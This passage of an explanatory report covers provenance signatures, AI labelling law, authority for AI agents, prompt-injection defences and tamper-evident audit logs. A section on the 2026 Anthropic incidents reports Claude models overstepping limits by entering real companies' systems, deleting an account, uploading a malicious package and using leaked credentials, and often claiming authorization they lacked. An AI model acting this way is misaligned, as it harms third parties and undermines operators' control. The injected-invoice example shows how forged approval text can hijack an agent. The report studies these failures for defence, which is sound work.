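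Even a timestamp may not be enough by itself. When the camera signs a picture, it can check with the authority whether its certificate is still good and store the signed response in the manifest. A stored "good" response and a timestamp together show that the certificate was in force on 3 September. Without a stored response, the validator can check online, but it should accept a revoked certificate only if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation and falls within the period that the authority's response covers. A response from December usually covers only a few days in December, so on a literal reading of this rule the September photograph would fail. The photographer is therefore safer if the camera stores the response when it signs the picture.

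The second row is more troubling, because the AI image can pass validation for the same reason as the genuine photograph. An authority could respond by choosing an earlier revocation date. C2PA notes in its security guidance that revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their timestamps. If the authority backdates the revocation to 1 September, an online check will reject the AI image, but also the genuine photograph from 3 September. A validator that relies on a stored "good" answer may still accept both.

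Backdating a revocation changes how validators treat the signatures from September, but not what the camera photographed. The authority has to decide whether it is worse to accept some forgeries or to reject some genuine photographs.

Revocation also has no effect if validators don't check for it. C2PA makes the online check optional because the request can reveal which picture someone is looking at. In November 2025, Nikon revoked the certificate behind Horshack's demonstration. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid, and another, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. The researchers want C2PA to make the check mandatory and to allow downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better than online checks. C2PA forbids these lists, partly because they can take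 a long time to download.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that they could replace a picture's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamping service certifies only the current time, so a replacement should only make a signature look newer. That could still discredit a genuine photograph if someone replaced its September timestamp with one from after the revocation.

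Certificates also expire. If a signature has no trusted timestamp, the validator checks the certificate against the current date, so a manifest can fail even though nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues cite an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the specification included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, did not address their remaining concerns.

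### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

C2PA is voluntary, but the European Union now requires companies to mark and label some AI content. Article 50(2) of its AI Act covers providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. They must ensure that generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video have a machine-readable mark, and that people can detect it.

Article 50(4) covers deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must visibly label deep fakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that could pass for genuine ones. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

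The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Providers may use watermarks, signed metadata or other methods, and may add the mark after the system has generated the content, which is practical for images but seldom for text. Providers don't have to record the full history that a C2PA manifest can hold.

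Minor edits do not need a mark. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar and removing dust spots from a photograph. But if a provider's system removes a person from a picture and this changes the picture's meaning, as it might in the flood photograph, the system must mark the picture.

Many people who spread AI content have no duty under Article 50. Someone who posts a deep fake for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only hosts other people's content. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks but does not say that Article 50 obliges them to.

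A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Labelling content as AI-generated does not excuse other violations, such as making a deep fake of an actor for an advertisement without the actor's consent.

### Which date decides

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, which the Commission explains in paragraph 153, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but it gave deployers no extra time.

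Under paragraph 154, nobody has to mark or label outputs or deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026. Public-interest text is exempt only if the deployer also published it before that date. The following examples assume that no other exception applies.

| Content | Generated | Published | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a system launched in 2025 | 10 September 2026 | Any date | No machine-readable mark yet |
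| Image from the same system | 10 December 2026 | Any date | Machine-readable mark |
| Advertiser's deep fake video | 20 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | No visible label |
| Advertiser's deep fake video | 10 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Visible label |
| AI article on a council's budget | 20 July 2026 | 25 July 2026 | No visible label |
| AI article on a council's budget | 20 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Visible label |

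AI generated both the advertiser's first video and the second article in July, and both reached the public in September. Their duties differ because the rule for the video depends on when it was generated, while the rule for the article depends on when it was published.

This fits the wording of Article 50(4), which applies to text only if someone publishes it to inform the public. It fits the law's purpose less well, because the Commission says the rules should reduce deception, and a deep fake from July can deceive people in September as easily as one from August. The Commission encourages deployers to label such videos but doesn't require it.

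A company that relies on the exemption also needs dated evidence from before 2 August, which it cannot create afterwards. If a regulator asks about an unlabelled deep fake, the advertiser might claim to have made it in July. Anyone can edit the date in an ordinary file, but a trusted timestamp from July would show that the video existed then.

Paragraph 154 does not mention images that older systems generated during the grace period, and the Commission does not settle whether providers must mark them later. Such a requirement would be odd, since the providers had no duty to mark the images at the time.

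### AI changes after an editor's approval

A publisher does not have to label a public-interest text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance of the text, including checking facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval does not count.

Review can therefore remove the duty to label a text without changing its origin. If a model writes an article on Monday and an editor checks it on Tuesday, the article is still AI-generated. But it needs no label if the newspaper publishes it on Wednesday and accepts responsibility for it, because the duty depends on both who or what wrote the text and what happened before publication.

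The approval covers only the version that the editor saw. If the editor approves the council article and an AI tool then rewrites it to fit the page, the newspaper must treat the new version as AI-generated, even if it is better. Under paragraph 136, a substantive AI change after the review makes the exception "void".

The newspaper could presumably meet the exception's conditions again by having an editor review the rewritten article before publishing it. Changing the approval time in its system to five o'clock would not help, because that would relabel the earlier review rather than add a new one. To show which version the editor approved, the newspaper could store the article's hash with the approval.

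### The Code of Practice

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code for marking and labelling AI-generated content, with practical steps for providers and deployers (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Under the first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique met all the law's requirements. They would also offer a free way to check content.

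A company that signs the code must still obey Article 50, but it can show compliance more easily. According to the guidelines, regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the code, and may receive more requests for information.

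### Rules in China and California

China's labelling rules for AI content took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add hidden labels to a file's metadata, and visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain that the user is then responsible for labelling it. The provider must also keep a record for at least six months.

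Chinese platforms also have to check uploaded files and label them according to the strength of the evidence that AI made them. If the metadata show that AI made a file, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata don't show this but the user says that AI made the file, the label is "possibly AI-generated". If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI, the label is "suspected AI content". Because platforms check files when people publish them, they can also identify AI content made before September 2025.

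California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must include a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system and the time of creation, and must offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. An amendment in October 2025 delayed the law's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also gave large platforms until 1 January 2027 to show users a file's provenance data and stop knowingly stripping it. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer hidden disclosures in new devices.

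| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the hidden mark | Providers | Providers | Large providers |
| Who adds the visible label | Deployers, for deep fakes and some text | Providers and platforms | Users, if they choose to |
| Does it cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must platforms do? | Nothing under Article 50, if they only host content | Check uploads and label them | Show and preserve provenance data from 2027 |

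If a social network removes the flood picture's manifest, the picture may also lose the hidden mark that the editing tool's provider added under Article 50. California's rule for platforms addresses this directly, while China requires the platform to look for a mark and add its own label.

### Whether to label old content

The Commission does not expect companies to audit their existing databases or change packaging already printed. Checking an archive of a million pictures by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take an employee more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

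Automatic detection is cheaper but would produce many false labels. If AI made 50,000 of the million pictures, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would put more than half of its labels on genuine photographs. Photographers would then have to prove that their pictures were genuine. A provider could identify its outputs more reliably if it kept copies of them, but it could not mark the copies on other people's computers.

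The argument against leaving old content alone is that a large stock of unmarked AI content makes a missing mark less informative. The size of this stock is hard to measure because the files carry no mark. Suppose a website has six million photographs and four million unmarked AI images. An unmarked picture then has a 40% chance of being AI-made. If people add a million photographs and a million properly marked AI images every year, this chance falls to 36% after one year and 27% after five. Marking new images helps slowly, and people can keep reposting the old ones.

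Cost and accuracy are strong arguments against requiring deployers to search their archives, but weaker ones against requiring a label from a deployer that knows it is about to publish an old deep fake. The advertiser with the video from July does not need a detector or an audit to identify it, and adding a label in September would cost almost nothing. Lawmakers could base the labeling duty for deep fakes on the publication date, as they do for public-interest text, and still exempt archives.

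## Authority for the actions of AI agents

The EU's transparency rules also cover AI agents that deal with people. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. This disclosure does not prove that the person named authorised the agent's actions. If an agent phones a shop and says it is acting for Nora, she may never have asked it to call, or may have asked it only to check the opening hours.

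An agent has authority for an act only if five conditions hold at the moment it acts:

1. Someone entitled to permit the act has granted permission.
2. The agent that acts is the one that received the permission.
3. The act falls within the permission's scope.
4. The permission has started and has not expired.
5. Nobody entitled to revoke the permission has done so.

Suppose Nora permits her agent to spend up to €80 of her money on a desk lamp by Friday. The agent has authority to buy one for €74 on Thursday. It has no authority to pay €95, to buy the lamp on Saturday, or to buy it on Thursday if Nora called off the purchase on Wednesday. If the money belongs to Nora's employer and she has no right to spend it, the agent has no authority to buy the lamp at all, even if her paperwork is in order.

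### One purchase from instruction to payment

If Nora gives the agent her card number and tells it to stay under €80, the shop can't see that limit. The limit also depends on the model's reliability and its resistance to attack, as South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They propose giving the agent signed tokens, short digital records that ordinary software can check. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of the user's identity.

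With payment added, Nora's purchase could go like this:

1. Nora logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token stating who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the first two tokens and states the limits (one lamp, €80, two named shops), the expiry date and where a shop can check for revocation.
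4. The agent finds a lamp for €74 and hands the payment to a checkout agent, with permission to pay that shop €74 and nothing else.
5. The checkout agent presents a payment mandate, a signed authorization containing a hash of the order.
6. The shop checks the signatures, the agent's identity, the amount, the dates and the revocation status. It also checks that nobody has used the mandate before. Then it takes the payment and returns a receipt.

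In step 4, the agent passes on less permission than it received. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) state in *AI Identity* that every delegation must narrow the permitted actions. Even if the agent wrote "€500" in the permission for the checkout agent, the shop should refuse any payment above €80, because the agent cannot pass on authority it does not have.

The hash in step 5 ties the mandate to one order, including its delivery address. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates of this kind. Other researchers have proposed a way to make each mandate usable only once.

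Agents can also exceed a shared spending limit by paying at the same time. Suppose Nora's employer gives its agents a joint budget of €500, and two of them each try to spend €300. If both read the balance before either pays, both see €500 and the company spends €600. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money in one indivisible step before issuing a single-use credential for the payment. Its protocol also checks that the agent's status is up to date each time a service relies on it.

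The standards cover only parts of this process. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handled a single delegation well, but no deployed standard could verify a longer chain, such as the one from Nora to her agent to the checkout agent. The Model Context Protocol, which many developers use to connect models to tools, does not cover identity. For payments, OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants.

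Many organisations have not met even the second condition. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents use the same key, the key doesn't show which of them is acting, and the company can't revoke it for one without cutting off the other nine.

### The confused deputy

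Checking an agent's permission does not show whose wishes the agent is carrying out. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

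Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the system and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. A check of the compiler's identity and permissions would have found nothing wrong.

An AI agent is easy to confuse in this way because a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, somebody writes text that causes the model to follow unintended instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the attack direct if the user supplies the text. In an indirect attack, the text arrives in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The sender of an email has no authority over the recipient's files, but the recipient's agent does. The attack works if the agent uses that authority for the sender.

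*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires that every action be traceable to an instruction from an authenticated user. A statement in the text that it comes from the user or an administrator does not meet this requirement, however closely the model reads it.

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and they use filters to detect them. These defences help, but Nasr and colleagues got past more than a dozen of them in a study cited in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

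### Trust levels for data

Ordinary access control allows or denies an agent's request to use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with information-flow control, which tracks data as it moves through the system. The difference matters because an agent can still do harm with a tool it is permitted to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that may send email and could therefore send out confidential data in a plausible message.

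In the simplest version, the software marks every piece of data as trusted or untrusted according to its source. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them. If trusted is 1 and untrusted is 0, then:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*))

A summary of nine trusted reports and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. The agent may show it to the user but must not rely on it for an action that requires trusted data. *SPA* (2026) traces this principle to the computer scientist Kenneth Biba.

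A second label can protect secrets by listing who may read each item. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them.

These labels are harder to falsify than a caption because the software assigns them from the recorded source, and nothing written in the data can change them. But if the initial assignment is wrong, such as when an administrator marks a public web page as trusted, the rule will pass on the mistake.

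### An invoice that claims approval

Suppose a company's agent may pay any invoice that the finance director has approved. An email arrives with an invoice for €4,800 and the line "Approved by the finance director". The company's policy is that the decision to pay, the amount and the bank account must all come from trusted data.

| Data | Source | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the invoices the director has approved" | An authorized employee | Trusted |
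| "Approved by the finance director" | The email | Untrusted |
| The agent's note "Approved, ready to pay" | The instruction and the email | Untrusted |
| Bank account printed on the invoice | The email | Untrusted |
| Approval for €4,800 | A system in which only the director can enter approvals | Trusted |
| Supplier's bank account | The company's verified records | Trusted |

The agent's note is untrusted because it depends on the email, even though it sounds official and the agent runs on the company's own computers. Copying the sentence into a spreadsheet would not make it trusted.

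The agent can instead get the list of approved invoices from the director's system and pay the €4,800 to the account in the company's records. If it took the account number from the email, a fraudster could supply their own account number for an invoice the director had approved.

The rule also blocks some honest requests. If the director approved the invoice by phone and entered nothing in the system, the line in the email is true, but the agent still won't pay.

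### CaMeL and FIDES

An agent that reads an email before deciding what to do lets untrusted text influence its decision. Two designs from 2025 avoid this by using two models. One plans the work and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. The planner can pass the contents of an email from one tool to another without reading them, by using a name such as "email 1" to refer to them.

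In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a complete program before the system reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Just before each tool call, CaMeL checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which is more flexible. Its planner may read untrusted data, but everything it then decides also counts as untrusted, so the software blocks consequential actions such as payments.

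Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text, and to none when its policy checks were also on.

The checks also stopped much useful work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

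| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of these failures were by design, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids for untrusted text. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up the names of the envelopes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

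CaMeL was safer than some later designs but completed less work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports results for both systems on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, but at least one attack succeeded against it.

Newer models make the original benchmark less informative. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found that all four models they tested resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks, even without policy checks. They then simulated the worst case by making their agent obey the injected text. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policy checks, depending on the model, but none succeeded with the checks in 735 runs per model.

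ELBA lowers the agent's privileges to the level of whatever source it has just read. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies, but its checks still reduced the number of tasks it completed. In the worst-case test, ELBA with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks with the checks and 523 without them. This test is better evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack than the 105 failed attacks are.

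Some of the drawbacks come from labels that are too cautious. If an agent reads ten documents and uses one, its answer takes the lowest trust level of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and tests a method that estimates which inputs affected the result. The method removed more label creep than any of seven alternatives, though not significantly more than one of them, and no attack passed the trust policy. But it kept the labels of only "almost all" the attacks' data flows. Its estimates can be wrong, so it is less certain than the simple rule of taking the lowest trust level.

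Information can also leak through an agent's choices. If an agent visits one website when a salary is above €50,000 and another when it is below, anyone who sees which site it visits learns which side of €50,000 the salary is on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tool calls.

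### Endorsement

The rule about the lowest trust level can never raise the trust level of the emailed invoice, however carefully the company checks it, but endorsement can. Suppose an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order, phones the supplier and confirms the bank account. If the company has authorised the clerk to vouch for invoices, the clerk can mark this one as trusted, and the agent may then use it.

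Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to FIDES in an agent called Prudentia. In their example, a harmless email contains ten tasks for the agent, each requiring a trusted instruction. Endorsement lets the user check the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user overlooks a harmful item in an email, the agent may carry it out.

Prudentia also gives the planner information about the policies, so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%). No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assumed that users would approve the necessary actions in successful tasks and stop any attack. The results therefore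 do not show how well real users would check the agent's actions.

Endorsement changes the email's label without changing where the email came from, which makes it look like the kind of relabeling that launders bad data. It is different if four conditions hold:

- The endorser is entitled to vouch for this data and this use. The clerk may confirm an invoice, but its sender may not.
- The check uses evidence from outside the data. The clerk must phone the number in the company's records, not the one printed on the invoice.
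- The endorsement covers only the version that the clerk checked. It does not extend to a corrected invoice or to the sender's next email.
- Untrusted input does not trigger the decision to endorse.

The last condition fails if the agent endorses every invoice marked "verified", because the sender then decides what the company trusts. An invoice's arrival can still start a routine review, but the invoice's text must not determine whether the review happens, who does it or whether the invoice passes it.

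In Prudentia, fixed software rules determine when a person must decide, so injected text can't switch off that requirement. But the model chooses which data to submit for endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that an attacker might manipulate what the person sees, and they leave the design of a safer screen to future work.

Software can also perform a limited kind of endorsement. FIDES allows the second model to answer a fixed question about an untrusted email with only "yes" or "no", and a policy may accept that answer. This prevents an attacker from passing instructions to the planner, but the damage from a false answer depends on what the company does with it. The method works well for "Does this email ask for a meeting?", where the worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, but a false "yes" to "Did the director approve this invoice?" is enough for fraud.

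### Approval after the act

Suppose the agent pays the €4,800 on Monday because of the line in the email, and the director finds out on Tuesday but approves the payment anyway. Where the law of ratification applies, her approval can settle who is responsible, for instance by making the payment the company's own rather than a mistake by the employee who set up the agent.

Her later approval can't replace the check that should have happened on Monday. That check was meant to stop the money before it left, and if the account belonged to a fraudster, the money may be gone. Getting it back would take a new payment in the other direction. If an agent deletes a folder without permission, the owner's later approval likewise does not restore the files, which can be recovered only from a copy made before the deletion.

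Access checks in software have no real equivalent of ratification. A server accepts or refuses a request when it arrives, so a token that a user signs on Tuesday can't undo the refusal of her agent's request on Monday.

A company can allow more time for approval by delaying the effect of an AI agent's action. It might hold large payments for 24 hours, or keep deleted files in a recoverable folder for 30 days. If a director reviews an invoice while the bank is holding the payment, she can still stop it.

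### The 2026 Anthropic incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Its September assessment covers all four but examines the fourth in less detail.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. They also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

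The description was false, and it could not have given the models authority over other companies' systems, because neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises was entitled to grant that authority. The first of the five conditions therefore failed, and would have failed even if a model had sincerely believed that everything it found was simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target company. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but still downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had authorization. It answered yes in 75% of samples. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered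 every time that the authorization did not cover such a system.

The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with extra information to find out what would stop the model.

| Information added | Runs in which the model still used the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly only reading |
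| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, information about permission made a large difference, while further evidence that the company was real made almost none.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. When Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its reasoning steps.

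Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a ten-hour task may therefore do little to limit what the model does at the end.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it also attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness. It cautions that the replays used edited transcripts and that AI models graded many of the answers. The evaluation organisation METR is conducting an independent investigation.

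Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports another incident, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. That access did not give it permission to use every system it could reach.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high to rely on a model's own judgment of its authority. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

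### Situations that no grant foresaw

Isolation suits a security exercise, but most agents have to deal with the outside world, and nobody can list everything they will meet there. Nora's lamp might sell out, leaving only a similar one for €84. An agent installing a program may need to follow a guide on a website its user has never heard of.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this work and found that its plans needed an average of 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and contained about 40 branches for possible events. Even a plan that long can fail to cover an unexpected message on the screen.

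One reply is to keep the grant narrow and accept that the agent will sometimes fail. If Nora's agent can't spend more than €80, she goes without a lamp for a few days, but that is better than giving the agent unlimited use of her card. South and colleagues recommend limiting the resources an agent can use, such as accounts, folders and websites, because these are easier to list than tasks. A model could turn Nora's plain-language instructions into formal rules, which she would check before they took effect.

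The agent can also ask for more authority when it needs it. For example, it might message Nora about the €84 lamp and pay only after she approves. This works when requests are rare, but South and colleagues warn that people who get too many start approving them without reading them. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed 19 for a similar completion rate because it asked only when an action failed a policy check.

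Nora could avoid the extra request by allowing "this lamp or a similar one, up to €90". The model judges which lamps are similar, and the payment service enforces the limit. Her permission covers lamps that neither she nor the agent had found when she gave it, so the agent does not need retroactive approval. If the agent buys a similar lamp for €84 and Nora dislikes it, she has still authorized the purchase.

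An agent needs a way to stop when its task turns out to be impossible within the limits. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically, and it went on to attack other companies' systems. When the researchers replayed this moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so did not work.

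## Audit logs and the time of recording

An audit log is a record of events that others can use to check what a system did. Without one, an investigator has to rely on traces the events left elsewhere, such as a payment on a bank statement. Anthropic's researchers could replay parts of the security incidents only because they still had transcripts of what the models had read and done.

### What an agent's log should contain

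Suppose a company's agent pays an invoice for €4,800 at 10:20 on Monday, and on Friday the finance director asks why. The table lists what the log should hold and what she could still find out without it.

| What to record | In this case | What the director could recover on Friday without a log |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The instruction, the email and anything else the model read | The email, if nobody deleted it, but not a web page that has changed since |
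| Model version | The weights, standing instructions and settings | The version, if the provider kept dated release records |
| Tool calls | The payment request and the bank's reply | The payment, but not a search that left no trace elsewhere |
| Permissions used | The approval the agent relied on, with its limits | Monday's rules, if the company kept old versions |
| Output | The text the model wrote | Nothing, unless someone received a copy |
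| Time | When each step happened | A rough range, from other dated records |

The log should identify the specific approval because an agent's authority depends on the permissions in force when it acts. It should also identify the running copy of the agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so the model version alone does not show which copy made a particular payment.

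The director cannot recover the output by running the model again, because random sampling will probably produce a different text. If the model wrote a 200-token note and each token had a 90% chance of being picked, the chance of getting the same note again is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. Saving the random numbers helps, but small rounding differences between computers can still change a token, and every later token depends on that one.

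### A model's later explanation

The director could ask the model why it paid the invoice. Its answer would be new text, computed from her question and any records the software gives it. The software normally discards the intermediate numbers from Monday's computation, so the model cannot consult them. If she shows it the email, it will probably write a plausible explanation, but a model that had nothing to do with the payment would probably do the same.

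Such explanations can be wrong even about simple tasks. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Explanations also vary between samples, as Claude Opus 4.7's did when Anthropic asked it about its authorization after one of the incidents. Such answers are useful evidence of how a model tends to respond to a transcript, but they are not records of the incident.

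The log should include the reasoning a model writes during a task, because that reasoning is a record made at the time. It shows what the model wrote before it acted, though not necessarily what caused the action.

### Hash chains

Anyone who can edit a log file can rewrite its history. A hash chain makes such changes detectable:

1. The software computes the hash of the first entry.
2. It joins each later entry to the previous hash and computes the hash of the two together.
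3. It regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an auditor.

If *eₙ* is entry number *n*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*)

Suppose the log has 500 entries and an employee changes the amount in entry 200 from €4,800 to €480. Hash 200 no longer matches its entry. If the employee recomputes hash 200, hash 201 no longer matches, and so on up to hash 500. A computer can recompute all 301 hashes in a fraction of a second, so the chain gives little protection if the employee controls every copy. But if the auditor already has the original hash 500, the altered log's last hash will not match it.

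### Keys that change and disappear

An intruder might break in before the auditor receives the latest hash. The software can protect recent entries with a message authentication code, a short tag computed from an entry and a secret key. Nobody can make a valid tag without the key. But the logging computer must hold the key to make the tags, so an intruder who takes over the computer also gets the key.

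In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed changing the key regularly and erasing the old one. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design the following year that changes the key after every entry and combines the tags with a hash chain. Leaving out its encryption, it works like this:

1. The auditor and the logging computer agree on a secret starting key, *k₁*, and the auditor stores a copy elsewhere.
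2. The computer uses *k₁* to make the tag for the first entry.
3. It computes the next key, *k₂* = H(*k₁*), and erases *k₁*.
4. It repeats these steps with a new key for every entry.

Suppose an intruder takes over the computer after entry 499. The only key left is *k₅₀₀*, and nobody can work backwards from it to *k₄₉₉*, because a hash function is practical to compute in only one direction. The intruder therefore cannot make a valid tag for a changed version of any earlier entry, a property cryptographers call forward security. The auditor can start from *k₁*, compute every later key and check all the tags.

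The method does not protect entries made after the break-in, since the intruder can use *k₅₀₀* and its successors to tag false ones. The intruder can also delete the last 20 entries, which makes the log look as though the computer stopped at entry 479. The auditor will notice only if he or she knows the log should be longer, for example because the computer reports its number of entries every hour. The method also fails if a forgotten backup contains *k₁*.

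The auditor could forge entries too, because the same key makes and checks the tags. If the company doesn't trust the auditor, it can use digital signatures whose secret keys change in a similar way. The auditor then needs only a public key, which can't produce signatures.

### Merkle trees

An auditor needs nearly all the later entries in a hash chain to check an early entry against the latest hash. With a million entries of one kilobyte each, that is about a gigabyte. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check the entry with much less data.

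The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. To check entry 3 in a log of eight entries, an auditor needs three other hashes. The auditor combines the hash of entry 3 with that of entry 4, combines the result with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and then combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the final hash equals the root that the auditor already has, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

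Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so the proof for one entry in a million-entry log takes about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a billion-entry log, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A similar short proof can show that a newer version of a log contains all of an older version unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof.

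### Linked timestamps

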